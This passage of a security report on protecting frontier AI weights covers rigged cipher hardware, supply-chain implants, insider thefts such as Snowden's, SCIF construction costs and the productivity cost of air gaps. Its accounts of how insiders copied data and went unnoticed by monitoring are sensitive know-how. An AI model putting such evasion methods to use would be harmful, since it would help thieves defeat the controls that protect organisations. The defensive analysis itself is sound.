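The NSA had designed the workings of one of the company's machines even before the purchase. One of its analysts had realized that a circuit could seem to produce an endless stream of random characters while really repeating itself often enough for the NSA to crack the pattern. In general, a cipher machine of this kind combines the message m with a random-looking stream k. If the same stretch of k encrypts two messages, a codebreaker can subtract one result from the other:

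(m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂.

The stream cancels out, and what remains is much easier to work on because ordinary language is predictable.

The two agencies wanted flaws that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that they could pass off as mistakes. Some of the company's engineers noticed the flaws anyway. Two became convinced that they could break one model by comparing only 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. Another had apparently fixed Syria's machines, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages.

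These engineers could study the designs for years, which few customers could do. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War in 1982, but a company expert reassured its officials and they kept buying. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 but resumed buying almost immediately. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company's ties to the West, and this protected them better than testing the machines protected other countries.

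The evidence for the Crypto AG case is very strong. According to the National Security Archive, reporters obtained a leaked 96-page CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officers. Neither government disputed the documents' authenticity. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, adds official confirmation. It found that from autumn 1993 Swiss intelligence had reliable information that foreign services owned the company and that it exported machines with weak encryption. Swiss intelligence then began collecting technical details to break the encryption itself.

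The scale is less certain. The *Post* counts more than 120 customer countries, while *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring) gives over sixty. People who ran the operation wrote or supplied much of its leaked history, and they may have exaggerated its success.

The NSA still had to intercept the customers' messages, because the rigged machines didn't secretly transmit anything to the CIA. The machines' weak encryption sometimes reduced months of codebreaking to seconds. A machine like this would be of little use against a network whose traffic never leaves one guarded building. But an AI developer that links its offices to a data center over outside cables depends on the encryption equipment at each end, and a flaw there could expose everything that crosses the link.

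The other clear case is Israel's sabotage of Hezbollah members' pagers, thousands of which exploded across Lebanon in September 2024. The explosions prove that the attackers had altered the pagers on a large scale before the users received them, but outsiders know less about exactly how they did it.

An attacker can subvert a whole product line, and the buyer may distribute it to his own people without noticing, as the pagers show. That doesn't mean anyone could do this to a leading AI chip, which is much more complicated and comes from a company with far more to lose. Pagers also receive radio messages, so an attacker can choose when to set them off. An implant on an isolated server would need a timer or have to react to something happening on the machine.

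### The Supermicro claim

In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro, an American company whose servers are common in data centers. Supermicro and the customers named in the story denied the report, and nobody has publicly confirmed it.

The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, and a government that found such a chip might have kept it secret. But independent experts could examine an altered board, and no one has produced one in the eight years since. The attack the story describes is plausible, but the evidence that it happened is considerably weaker than the CIA's own history of Crypto AG, and too weak for a developer to treat the story as a precedent.

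An attacker could alter other hardware instead of the AI chip. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns about the small controllers that let administrators manage servers remotely, because an attacker who takes over the management system could spread through a whole cluster. Network cards, switches and their built-in software are also possible targets.

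Official guidance on hardware altered before delivery is still incomplete. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, leaves the supply chain to a related initiative.

### Hiding the destination and guarding the shipment

A buyer can make interdiction harder by ordering through an intermediary or taking items at random from a shop's stock, so that the attacker doesn't know which box to open. This could work well for laptops, spare parts and network equipment that a developer buys in small numbers. It is much less practical for AI chips, since few customers order tens of thousands at once and the supplier would probably know who was buying. Neither method helps if an attacker alters every unit at the factory.

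Guarded transport has the same limit. Guards and tamper-evident seals can protect a server between the factory and the data center, but they don't help if the server was altered before it left the factory. Many parts also travel between several companies before the server is assembled, so the developer would have to protect those shipments too.

### Inspecting a sample

The formula for finding bugged servers in a data center also applies to new deliveries. If an attacker has altered 5 units in a delivery of 10,000 and inspectors examine 500 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

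1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 percent.

The table shows how this changes with the sample size and the number of altered units, assuming that inspectors recognize every altered unit they examine.

| Units inspected, out of 10,000 | If 5 are altered | If 50 are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 percent | 40 percent |
| 500 | 23 percent | 92 percent |
| 1,000 | 41 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 4,500 | 95 percent | Almost 100 percent |

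Sampling therefore works much better against an attacker who needs to alter many units. A saboteur who wants to disable a whole cluster might need to alter hundreds, unless damage to one unit can spread to others. A spy who wants an encryption key might need to alter only one, and inspecting 500 units would then have a 5 percent chance of finding it.

Inspectors also miss some alterations. If they recognize an altered unit only half the time, the 23 percent falls to about 12 percent. Some inspections also destroy the unit. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, destroying 500 units would cost $15 million, and destroying 4,500 would cost $135 million.

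If the manufacturer has altered every unit, every unit in a sample will be altered, but inspectors may have no unaltered unit to compare them with. They would have to compare the product with its design, and the Crypto AG case shows that the flaw may be in the design itself.

### Buying from two suppliers

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every link between sites, so a spy has to defeat both. If each supplier independently had a 10 percent chance of being compromised (an invented figure), the chance that both were compromised would be 1 percent.

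Suppliers with different names may not be independent. The *Post* reports that the CIA used money from Crypto AG to secretly acquire a second encryption company and prop up a third. A customer who bought from two of these firms for safety could have ended up with two machines under CIA influence. A developer should therefore check who owns its suppliers.

A second supplier helps much less with AI chips than with encryption devices. Two encryption devices in a row protect the same data twice, but if a developer runs its model on two makes of chip, both handle the weights, and a flaw in either could expose them. With the same invented figures, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises from 10 to 19 percent. Two makes of chip would still help against sabotage, because half the cluster might keep working.

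Buyers may not find a suitable second supplier. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that only a few companies make the key AI hardware, which leaves buyers with less bargaining power. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for other safeguards where the market offers too little choice.

### Checking suppliers and components

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also requires a developer to keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continually and buy from lists of approved manufacturers. Security requirements must extend to the suppliers' own suppliers, several companies back. These measures would help against a careless subcontractor or a counterfeiter, but less against a company like Crypto AG, where almost none of the employees knew, or could have told an assessor, who the owners were.

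The standard calls for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests of components before first use and periodically afterwards. A developer must also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to check that their security features work. For example, a chip should reject built-in software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, which makes it harder for someone who intercepts a shipment to replace that software. But a chip could pass every test and still contain an extra circuit that nobody thought to look for, and the signature gives no protection if the manufacturer itself signs hostile software.

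The developer has to ask for these features while the chip is being designed. The standard warns that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass all the other protections. It suggests that the US government's Trusted Foundry program, which approves chip suppliers for sensitive work, could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working for the government.

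Since some altered hardware may get through, a developer also has to limit what it can do. Under the standard, hardware rather than software caps how much data can leave a weight enclave per second, so even an undetected implant can't send out a whole model in a reasonable time. The implant could still send a short key, and the device that enforces the cap could have been altered too. The cap also doesn't prevent sabotage. A developer could check for sabotage by repeating some calculations on machines from a different supplier and comparing the results, but would probably miss an implant that made only rare errors.

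## Authorized people who carried secrets out

In some of the largest known losses from isolated networks, people with permission to use the network copied files and got the copies out. They used no malware or altered hardware. American courts and official reviews have documented four such cases.

### Chelsea Manning and SIPRNet

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq in 2009 and 2010, worked in a SCIF and used SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network. MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014) reports that she gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 military and State Department documents and some battlefield video. She pleaded guilty to some charges and a military judge convicted her of others, according to the appeal court's opinion, FindLaw's *United States v. Manning*. President Obama later commuted most of her 35-year sentence.

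Chelsea Manning carried files out on ordinary recordable discs. The Army learned of it months later, in May 2010, when a hacker she had confided in online reported her.

Manning's lawyers argued on appeal that she had permission to view the documents, and that using Wget, a program that downloads many files quickly, didn't change that. The court rejected this argument, according to the Courage Foundation's *Military court rejects Chelsea Manning's appeal*, but it was close to accurate as a description of the network's security. Although her job may have required her to open any one of the documents, it can't have required her to copy 700,000 of them, and no control stopped her from doing so.

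### Edward Snowden and the NSA

Edward Snowden was a contractor who maintained computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began mass downloads on July 12, 2012, and removed more than 1.5 million documents. They came from the NSA's internal network and JWICS, a top-secret network that the intelligence agencies share. His employer started looking for him on June 3, 2013, because he hadn't come back from leave. The first newspaper story appeared two days later, nearly 11 months after the downloads began.

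Snowden also used Wget, which the NSA kept on its networks for legitimate work. He then used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' drives, and got several colleagues to give him their login credentials. Another administrator noticed that his personal drive was unusually full and asked him about it, but he gave an explanation that fit his job. His work also involved moving large numbers of files between servers, so the copying set off no alarms. After he changed jobs in 2013, he had to drive 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to get files out.

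The committee thought fairly simple measures would have prevented the loss or greatly reduced it. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of download tools, disabled ports on computers whose users didn't need them, and required two people for any transfer to removable media.

The committee was openly hostile to Snowden and did not interview him or his co-workers directly. Its figure of 1.5 million documents is the intelligence agencies' estimate of how many he removed. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 of them, and it is unclear who else has seen the rest.

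### The CIA's Vault 7 loss

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. The estimate is so wide because the network kept too few records to narrow it. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

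The tools came from DevLAN, a software development network separate from the CIA's main one. DevLAN was accredited and met every agency requirement of the time, but its users shared administrators' passwords and could open old data indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools weren't compartmented, and DevLAN had no effective controls on removable media. Nobody monitored what users did, so the CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. The task force wrote that if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

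The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the finished versions of the tools, which were in a better-protected DevLAN folder of several terabytes. Its reasons included that so large a folder was harder to export, and that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when better ones were in the folder. Large size may therefore offer a little protection, but a 1-terabyte model is smaller than that folder, and the employee may have taken 34 terabytes.

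### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. In 2022 and 2023 he shared classified information on Discord, a chat service. Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023) reports that he had access to JWICS. The Washington Times (2023) reports that he leaked more than 40 images, mostly about the war in Ukraine. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

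Forty images are far fewer than 700,000 documents, but they dealt with an ongoing war. The size of a leak is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, and a cap on how much data can leave a network would not have stopped this one.

The Air Force's inspector general blamed a lack of supervision and found that staff had confused access to a classified system with a "need to know" what was on it. Technicians need access to a system to repair it, but they rarely need to read the intelligence it holds. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that the Air Force relieved the wing's commander and took the wing's intelligence group off its mission. Eight months after Teixeira's arrest, other units were still doing that group's work. An AI developer might similarly have to suspend a whole research team because of one member's wrongdoing.

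### How the thefts came to light

| Case | Was the network isolated? | What left | General route | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Yes, though SIPRNet reaches many sites | More than 700,000 documents and some video | Recordable discs | A hacker she had confided in, within months |
| Snowden | Yes, though both networks reach many sites | An estimated 1.5 million documents | Removable media | The press, after nearly 11 months |
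| Vault 7 | Yes, separate from the CIA's main network | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Probably removable media | WikiLeaks, after about a year |
| Teixeira | Yes, though JWICS reaches many sites | More than 40 images | Photographs of documents | People who saw the images online, after about a year |

Monitoring did not uncover any of these thefts. Each came to light because the thief told someone or the material appeared in public. Spies avoid both, so the public record probably overrepresents leakers relative to spies.

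### Whether isolation makes people careless

An air gap narrows the list of suspects, because stealing from an isolated network generally requires someone with access to the site or its terminals. This helps investigators only if the organization knows who had that access and what they did. Motherboard reports that when Snowden left, the NSA had no reliable list of people with privileged access to its networks or of people allowed to use removable media.

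Isolation may also encourage carelessness inside the boundary. The CIA task force found that the agency had been slow to monitor systems "not connected to the main enterprise network", although it had been an early leader in securing the main network. People who believe no outsider can reach a network have less reason to worry about what happens on it, and a security team can't watch a disconnected network from its usual desks without extra equipment and staff.

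The task force, however, blamed limited resources, resistance from staff, and a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security", rather than isolation itself. Units had built their own systems outside central control because they wanted speed, and no single officer was responsible for keeping all of them secure. All of that could happen on a connected network. The NSA's networks were also isolated, yet they logged much of what users did. Although the CIA's experience is good evidence that an isolated network can be badly run, it only weakly suggests that isolation was the cause.

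AI companies also value speed and collaboration, so they would probably face the same temptation. A developer that had just spent heavily on an air gap might struggle to justify spending more on controls for its own staff.

### Controls on people and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give fewer people access. Suppose each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing something over some period. The chance of at least one theft is then about 63 percent with 1,000 people and about 5 percent with 50. The people who lose access have to wait for someone else to fetch things for them, and some will take the change as a sign that the company doesn't trust them.

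Administrators are the hardest group to cut. Snowden and Teixeira both maintained computers, and DevLAN's users shared administrators' passwords. After Snowden's leak, the NSA had a large budget and a strong incentive to act, and it planned 40 measures against insiders. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the agency reduced the number of systems administrators and introduced two-person access controls. But the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps* (2016) found that, three years after the leak, the NSA had effectively carried out only four of the seven measures audited, some of them partially. According to the House Intelligence Committee, reducing the number of users with privileged access was among the measures the NSA failed to carry out effectively.

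Disabling ports costs little and barely affects most employees. The few who need to move files have to go through an authorized colleague, which causes delays. Disabling ports would have obstructed Snowden, and probably Manning if disc drives had been disabled too, but it doesn't stop someone from photographing a page.

A two-person rule requires two people to approve or carry out a sensitive action, so a thief needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Such colleagues may be easy to find, since several of Snowden's gave him their credentials. Government guidance reproduced in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also warns organizations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could be dangerous. The rule also takes up researchers' time and makes colleagues responsible for policing one another.

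Logs help only if somebody reads them and knows what each person's job normally looks like, and Snowden's copying looked like part of his job. Reviewers can combine logs with personnel records, since some insiders quarrel with colleagues before they steal. Snowden began his mass downloads a few weeks after a manager reprimanded him over an argument about a software update. But suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees have a similar argument in a year and one of those 100 is a thief. If the company investigates all of them, it will wrongly suspect 99 people, some of whom may decide never to complain again. That would be a serious loss at an AI company, where managers need to hear about safety problems.

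Snowden repeatedly passed the vetting meant to catch untrustworthy people before they get access. In a 2011 review of his background, investigators didn't check his previous employment at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there, and they got character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. The CIA had refused him access in 2010 because of an entry in a shared clearance database. The NSA had checked the same database in 2009 before approving him, but too early to see the entry. It is unclear whether the entry would have changed the NSA's decision.

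### Five tiers of staff

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes a private version of government clearances. A developer would assign every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the model weights. Everyone would fill in a form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. For the top two levels, the developer would also interview the candidate and references. It would rescreen SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13.

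Restrictions on private life increase with the level. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 staff must also give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part whenever two people authorize an operation on the weights. The isolated network, including every terminal that can access it, is kept in hardened areas called "Red Zones," where two authorized people must be present at all times. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and even SenL-4 employees need a custodian to escort them. These rules make it hard to keep the top tier small, because if hundreds of researchers work on the isolated network, the developer must either give them all the highest clearance or have custodians accompany them all day.

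The standard leaves open whether private vetting can stop a determined state. A company cannot legally consult many of the sources available to a government investigator. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two possible solutions. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might need new legislation. Companies could also adopt the five tiers on their own, though government information would help them greatly.

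The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* adds two problems that matter especially to AI companies, many of which hire internationally and have offices in California. One is how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard. The other is whether California and Illinois law allows enough monitoring of employees.

Government vetting would help most against an applicant whom a foreign service has already recruited, because intelligence agencies may know about the connection and a company usually can't. It is much less useful against someone who decides to steal after being hired. Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and the CIA employee had all been vetted by the government.

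## What secure facilities cost to build

Public prices for SCIFs are either old or come from people with something to sell. The US Army Corps of Engineers published a detailed costing method in 2012. Trade magazines give more recent prices, mostly without explaining them.

### The Army Corps method

USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) is a tool for early budgets. It starts with a baseline, the price per square foot of an ordinary government office of the same size in the same place. It then adds one sum for construction and another for security labor, which pays people to protect the site and watch the workers:

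extra construction cost = baseline × sum of construction factors

extra security labor cost = baseline × sum of labor factors

The Corps uses the example of a brigade headquarters in the United States that contains a 7,500-square-foot SCIF, with a baseline cost of $252.40 per square foot.

| Attribute | In the example | Construction factor | Security labor factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 0.40 | 0.30 |
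| Risk | Low or medium technical threat | 0 | 0.50 |
| Radio shielding | None, only soundproofing | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Location | United States | 0 | 0 |
| Supply of workers | United States | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The SCIF therefore adds about $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security labor, or $3.2 million in all. The headquarters would cost about $7 million without it, so the SCIF raises the price of the building by 46 percent while taking up 17 percent of the floor area.

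With radio shielding, the extra cost would rise from $3.2 million to about $4.7 million. Building abroad costs even more. In the Corps's example for a friendly country, security labor alone costs almost $4 million. For a shielded SCIF of this size in an unfriendly country, with the highest risk rating and no American workers nearby, the labor factors add up to 3.3, so guarding the construction would cost more than three times as much as building an ordinary office. That expense seems more reasonable given the State Department's estimate that replacing a bugged embassy in Moscow would cost $270 million.

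Adding the ordinary office back in gives the total price of a SCIF as a multiple of that office. These multiples are for a US site with a low or medium threat:

| Size of SCIF | Without radio shielding | With radio shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 square feet | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Over 50,000 square feet | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The guidance expired in 2014, and its dollar figures are out of date. The multiples are probably less outdated, but the Corps doesn't show how it arrived at them, and they look like rounded judgments.

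It may also overestimate the cost of security labor in the United States. Lynch and Heup, two Navy engineers, say in their 2024 training presentation *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* that projects there don't normally need construction surveillance technicians, who watch for people planting bugs. The risk factor that covers this surveillance accounts for about $950,000 of the $3.2 million in the Corps's example. A developer that wants to keep out a determined state might want the technicians anyway, because walls are hard to inspect once closed.

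### Prices from the trade

Area Development, a magazine for companies choosing business sites, gave the range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot in early 2025. *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, an article in the property news outlet Bisnow, says that SCIF construction often costs more than $500 per square foot. Neither article explains where its figure comes from or whether it covers a whole new building or only the work inside an existing one, a difference that could account for much of the spread.

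The people Bisnow interviewed are designers and brokers, who earn money when companies build SCIFs. This could bias the prices they quote in either direction, since a high figure makes their expertise look necessary and a low one attracts clients. Fisher, who manages security for a defense contractor and so is closer to the buyer's side, says a SCIF costs "several times" as much as a traditional office, which roughly agrees with the Corps's multiples.

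None of these sources gives a separate price for renovation, but they suggest it isn't cheap. Area Development says contractors may have to strip some old SCIFs back to the building's shell to add protection against radio leaks. Stolley and colleagues, who are property lawyers, warn that upgrading a SCIF can cost more than rebuilding it, and that nobody can work there during the upgrade. An AI developer converting its existing offices would have similar problems and would need to move its researchers elsewhere during the work.

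### What drives the cost and the delay

Radio shielding has the largest construction factor in the Corps's method. It has to cover the walls, ceiling and doors, and builders must also deal with every cable, pipe and duct that passes through them. Contractors doubt that shielding is always worth the money. In a March 2026 meeting transcript published by NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss the rules for classified work, contractors' representative Christopher Stolkey complained that a tool the government was developing to assess the risk of radio leaks seemed to be rating everything as high risk. He said this would force companies to tear out walls and put them back.

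Stolkey suspected that senior security managers with an extra million dollars would spend it on insider threats, hacking and supply chains before shielding. He was speaking for the companies that pay for the security, but these priorities match the public record of breaches fairly well.

The supply of workers also affects construction costs. In 2025 an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) told the committee that the government was considering allowing only US citizens to build SCIFs, which would exclude permanent residents. When asked in March 2026, ODNI's representative didn't know whether the rule was still under consideration. A developer building for itself could set its own rule, but a stricter one would leave it with fewer workers to hire.

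Small rooms cost more per square foot because a vault door, an alarm system and a security plan cost about the same for ten people as for a hundred. By the Corps's multiples, thirty unshielded rooms of just under 5,000 square feet each would cost about 20 percent more than one large SCIF with the same total floor area. Separate rooms might still be worth the extra cost if they kept research teams from seeing one another's secrets.

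Contractors say accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, and Area Development warned that this could double. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, construction and accreditation together take 12 to 24 months or longer. These estimates are compatible because the stages overlap. Lynch and Heup say accreditation begins during planning, when officials must agree that the SCIF is necessary and that no existing one would do. Officials must also approve a construction security plan and decide what protection the room needs against leaking signals.

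According to Bisnow, companies usually wait for a signed contract before they start building because agencies' requirements differ slightly. A developer that only followed the published standard could skip the approvals and start sooner, but it would not get an official inspection.

### Which rules apply

Published accounts differ on which rules builders must follow. Bisnow, like Stolley and colleagues, treats the revision of ICD 705 as finished and dates it to March 2025. Cushman & Wakefield told its clients in 2026 that version 1.5.1 of the specifications, from July 2021, still applied.

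The official record supports Cushman & Wakefield. According to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), an ODNI official said in May 2025, two months after the supposed release, that her office planned to revise all 14 chapters of the technical specifications. Contractors were still waiting in March 2026. Most of the rules in force may be older than their date suggests, because the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's cover memo for version 1.5.1 describes changes to only one chapter of the March 2020 version.

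The confusion probably began with the January 2025 memo that set the 2028 deadline. Many older SCIFs fell short of the existing standard, so the deadline must have felt much like a new rule to their owners. Some builders had also already faced stricter requirements. Lynch and Heup report that the Navy has required protection against radio leaks in all of its new SCIFs since January 2023.

The claim that the government withdrew contractors' compliance plans in May 2026 comes from Cushman & Wakefield, a property broker, rather than from a published official document, so it is less certain. The broker also says that existing SCIFs may have to meet the revised standard when it arrives, and it advises clients not to delay investment. That may be good advice, but the broker has a commercial interest in giving it.

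If the revision does require shielding everywhere, the Corps's multiples suggest that a large SCIF would cost about a third more. A developer that handles no classified intelligence could leave the shielding out.

### An office for 1,000 researchers

Suppose a developer wants to put 1,000 researchers in a SCIF-style office, with 150 square feet each. It needs 150,000 square feet. At the trade prices, that costs

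150,000 × $350 = $52.5 million to 150,000 × $1,000 = $150 million,

or $52,500 to $150,000 per researcher. At Bisnow's $500, the total is $75 million.

The Corps method gives about $95 million without shielding and $125 million with it, in 2012 prices. These figures use the baseline from the brigade headquarters, which is probably too high for such a large office. Both fall within the trade range, but that range is so wide that this is only weak confirmation.

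The developer would pay for an office anyway, so only part of the total is the extra cost of security. If the Corps's multiples still hold, that part is 60 to 70 percent, or very roughly $30 million to $105 million. The developer could save some of this by making the secure area smaller, and Bisnow reports that designers increasingly put kitchens and bathrooms outside it.

These figures leave out land, computers and the guards' wages after the building opens. They also leave out lost working time, which could easily matter more to a company in a race.

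### The data center

The office is cheap compared with the data center it would connect to. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". At $20 billion, the low end of that estimate, the most expensive version of the office would add less than 1 percent to the cost.

Nevo's estimate is hard to use for anything more precise because he doesn't say how many facilities the money would buy or how large they would be. He expects the Defense Department to handle physical security and intelligence agencies to handle counterintelligence, but he gives no cost breakdown, so it is unclear whether the total includes the AI chips or the power supply.

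The estimate could mean different things depending on whether it includes chips and how many. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion and a million cost $30 billion. If chips are included, a million of them could use up the whole budget, while 100,000 would leave most of it for other things.

A developer deciding whether to build to SL5 needs to know the premium over an ordinary data center:

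premium = (cost of secure site − cost of ordinary site) / cost of ordinary site.

Nevo's figure doesn't show how much security adds to the cost of a site, and neither he nor the trade sources estimate that premium. If a secure site costs $30 billion, the premium is 11 percent if the ordinary version would have cost $27 billion and 100 percent if it would have cost $15 billion. Nevo's figure is consistent with both. The isolated data centers that cloud companies run for government agencies would be a natural comparison, but a company's total investment in them would reveal the premium only if the company also said what the same computing capacity would have cost without the security.

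The Corps's factors allow a rough guess at one part of the premium, the cost of building the data center like a SCIF. For a large, shielded US site, the extra construction and labor factors add up to 2.3. Suppose the data center has a million square feet of floor. At the 2012 baseline, the extra cost is

1,000,000 × $252.40 × 2.3 ≈ $580 million.

Doubling this to allow generously for inflation gives about $1.2 billion, or 4 percent of a $30 billion project. The Corps designed its method for offices, and shielding a building full of hot machines may be much harder. But the estimate would have to be several times too low for walls, doors and construction guards to make up a large share of the total cost.

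The larger unknowns are therefore probably the equipment and the people. Nobody can price shielded racks, redesigned chips or staff vetting by the square foot, and some of the hardware doesn't exist yet. Delays could also be expensive. If a developer has $3 billion of chips that stay useful for five years, each month they sit idle waiting for security work wastes about $50 million of their value. Three idle months would cost as much as the most expensive version of the researchers' office.

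## What isolation costs the people who work behind it

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much an air gap slows a frontier AI developer. The evidence consists of complaints from people who do classified work, opinions from AI and security researchers, and a few studies of related questions. It shows fairly well where people lose time, but gives little idea of how much time a developer would lose.

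### No internet and no phones

A researcher on an air-gapped network can't look up an error message, download a software library or consult an outside AI system, unless somebody has already brought a copy inside. If a fraction f of the work depends on outside tools, and losing them makes that part take k times as long, the whole job takes

1 − f + f × k

times as long. Suppose that part takes three times as long. A researcher who relies on outside tools for 20 percent of the work then needs 40 percent more time overall, while one who relies on them for 5 percent needs only 10 percent more. (These numbers are invented.) The loss could therefore vary a lot between teams in the same company.

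Yonatan Cale, who worked as a developer on an air-gapped network for about six years, calls working that way annoying but doable, and thinks a company could do a lot to make it more comfortable.

Staff also have to wait for data. *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), by members of INSA, an association of US intelligence contractors and officials, says that research staff constantly need to move data from unclassified networks to secure ones, and that obstacles at various companies and agencies make this inefficient. It doesn't give transfer times. AI researchers might be affected more than most because they use large datasets and a lot of outside code.

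AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the ban on personal devices can extend even to fitness trackers. Being out of reach of a child's school all day may bother people more than the few minutes it takes to walk to a phone locker. INSA wants staff to be able to use their phones during breaks and check personal email at work. It also complains that rules which treat all wireless devices alike make it nearly impossible for people with pacemakers or hearing aids to work in a SCIF. A private developer could write better rules that avoid some of these problems without weakening the air gap.

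### A second person for sensitive work

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives two examples of how strong security would slow research. Researchers would lose internet access, and whenever one of them wanted to do something unusual with the weights, a randomly chosen colleague would have to inspect all the code and commands in detail. He doesn't think extra physical security would be much of a difficulty, which fits the fact that walls and doors cost little compared with a data center.

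The review takes up the colleague's time and makes the researcher wait. Suppose researchers spend 20 percent of their hours on work that needs review, and each hour of it takes half an hour to check. Reviewing then uses another 10 percent of the staff's time. A researcher who needs ten reviews a week and waits two hours for each spends 20 hours waiting, although he can do other things in the meantime. The company could shorten the wait by paying reviewers to be on call.

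Vetted software interfaces of the kind Nevo suggests could handle common operations, so that fewer jobs need review. They would help least with new kinds of experiments, which wouldn't have an interface yet.

### Where researchers would have to work

Clubic relayed Steven Adler's objection that isolating the data centers would practically require research teams to move into them. Ziyad Edher, who works on infrastructure and security at Anthropic, seems to agree that distance is the main problem. A summary of his conference talk, *So you think you can airgap? (No.)* (Edher, 2026), describes a true air gap as impractical for remote research.

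*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the methods behind AI progress, gives a more detailed list of restrictions. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. Each level adds to the one before, and the top two would change daily life the most.

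| | ISL4 | ISL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Air-gapped networks for sensitive work, and no wireless internet in secure buildings | Complete isolation for the most protected insights |
| AI coding assistants | Only those that run locally | No further rule |
| Remote work | Only from approved fixed locations | None on protected insights |
| Travel | Strict rules on trips abroad | Further limits, including bans |
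| Home life | Staff report relationships, and the company reviews their publications and social media | Living quarters on site |
| Access to secrets | Two people or a team for the most sensitive insights | Cleared staff, who may not work in more than one of the top compartments |

ISL4 still allows remote work from approved fixed places, such as secure offices away from the data center. Cale suggests something similar for people who like to work from home. ISL5 is closer to what Adler describes, though the approved site where people live and work wouldn't have to be the data center.

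Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ban on working in several compartments particularly challenging because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. If a company divided 1,000 researchers into ten equal compartments, about 90 percent of the possible pairs could no longer discuss their secret work. Most of those pairs would never have talked anyway, but nobody can predict which conversations would have produced a good idea.

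The RAND team consulted 20 experts through worksheets and a two-day workshop in May 2025, and held eight interviews. The experts disagreed sharply about whether security measures that would reduce productivity were worth it for a particular organization, though both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so the agreement about expense comes mostly from people who secure systems, rather than people who would have to do research under these measures.

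### Hiring people and keeping them

INSA quotes a SCIF manager as saying "It is very hard to attract talent to do work in a SCIF" when people can earn more working from home, without restrictions on their private lives. INSA suggests something like a 25 percent bonus for staff who spend at least three-quarters of the month in a SCIF. At an assumed salary of $500,000, the bonus would cost a developer with 1,000 researchers $125 million a year. That is more than the highest estimate of the one-time extra cost of a secure office for them, about $105 million.

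INSA's paper is informed opinion and contains no survey of staff. INSA's members include contractors who compete for cleared workers and would benefit if the government paid more on its contracts, as the paper recommends. But the paper's complaint is plausible, and it probably applies even more to AI researchers, who can easily find well-paid work elsewhere.

Vetting causes a delay before new staff can start. The average number of recruits waiting at any time is

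recruits waiting = people hired per year × wait in years.

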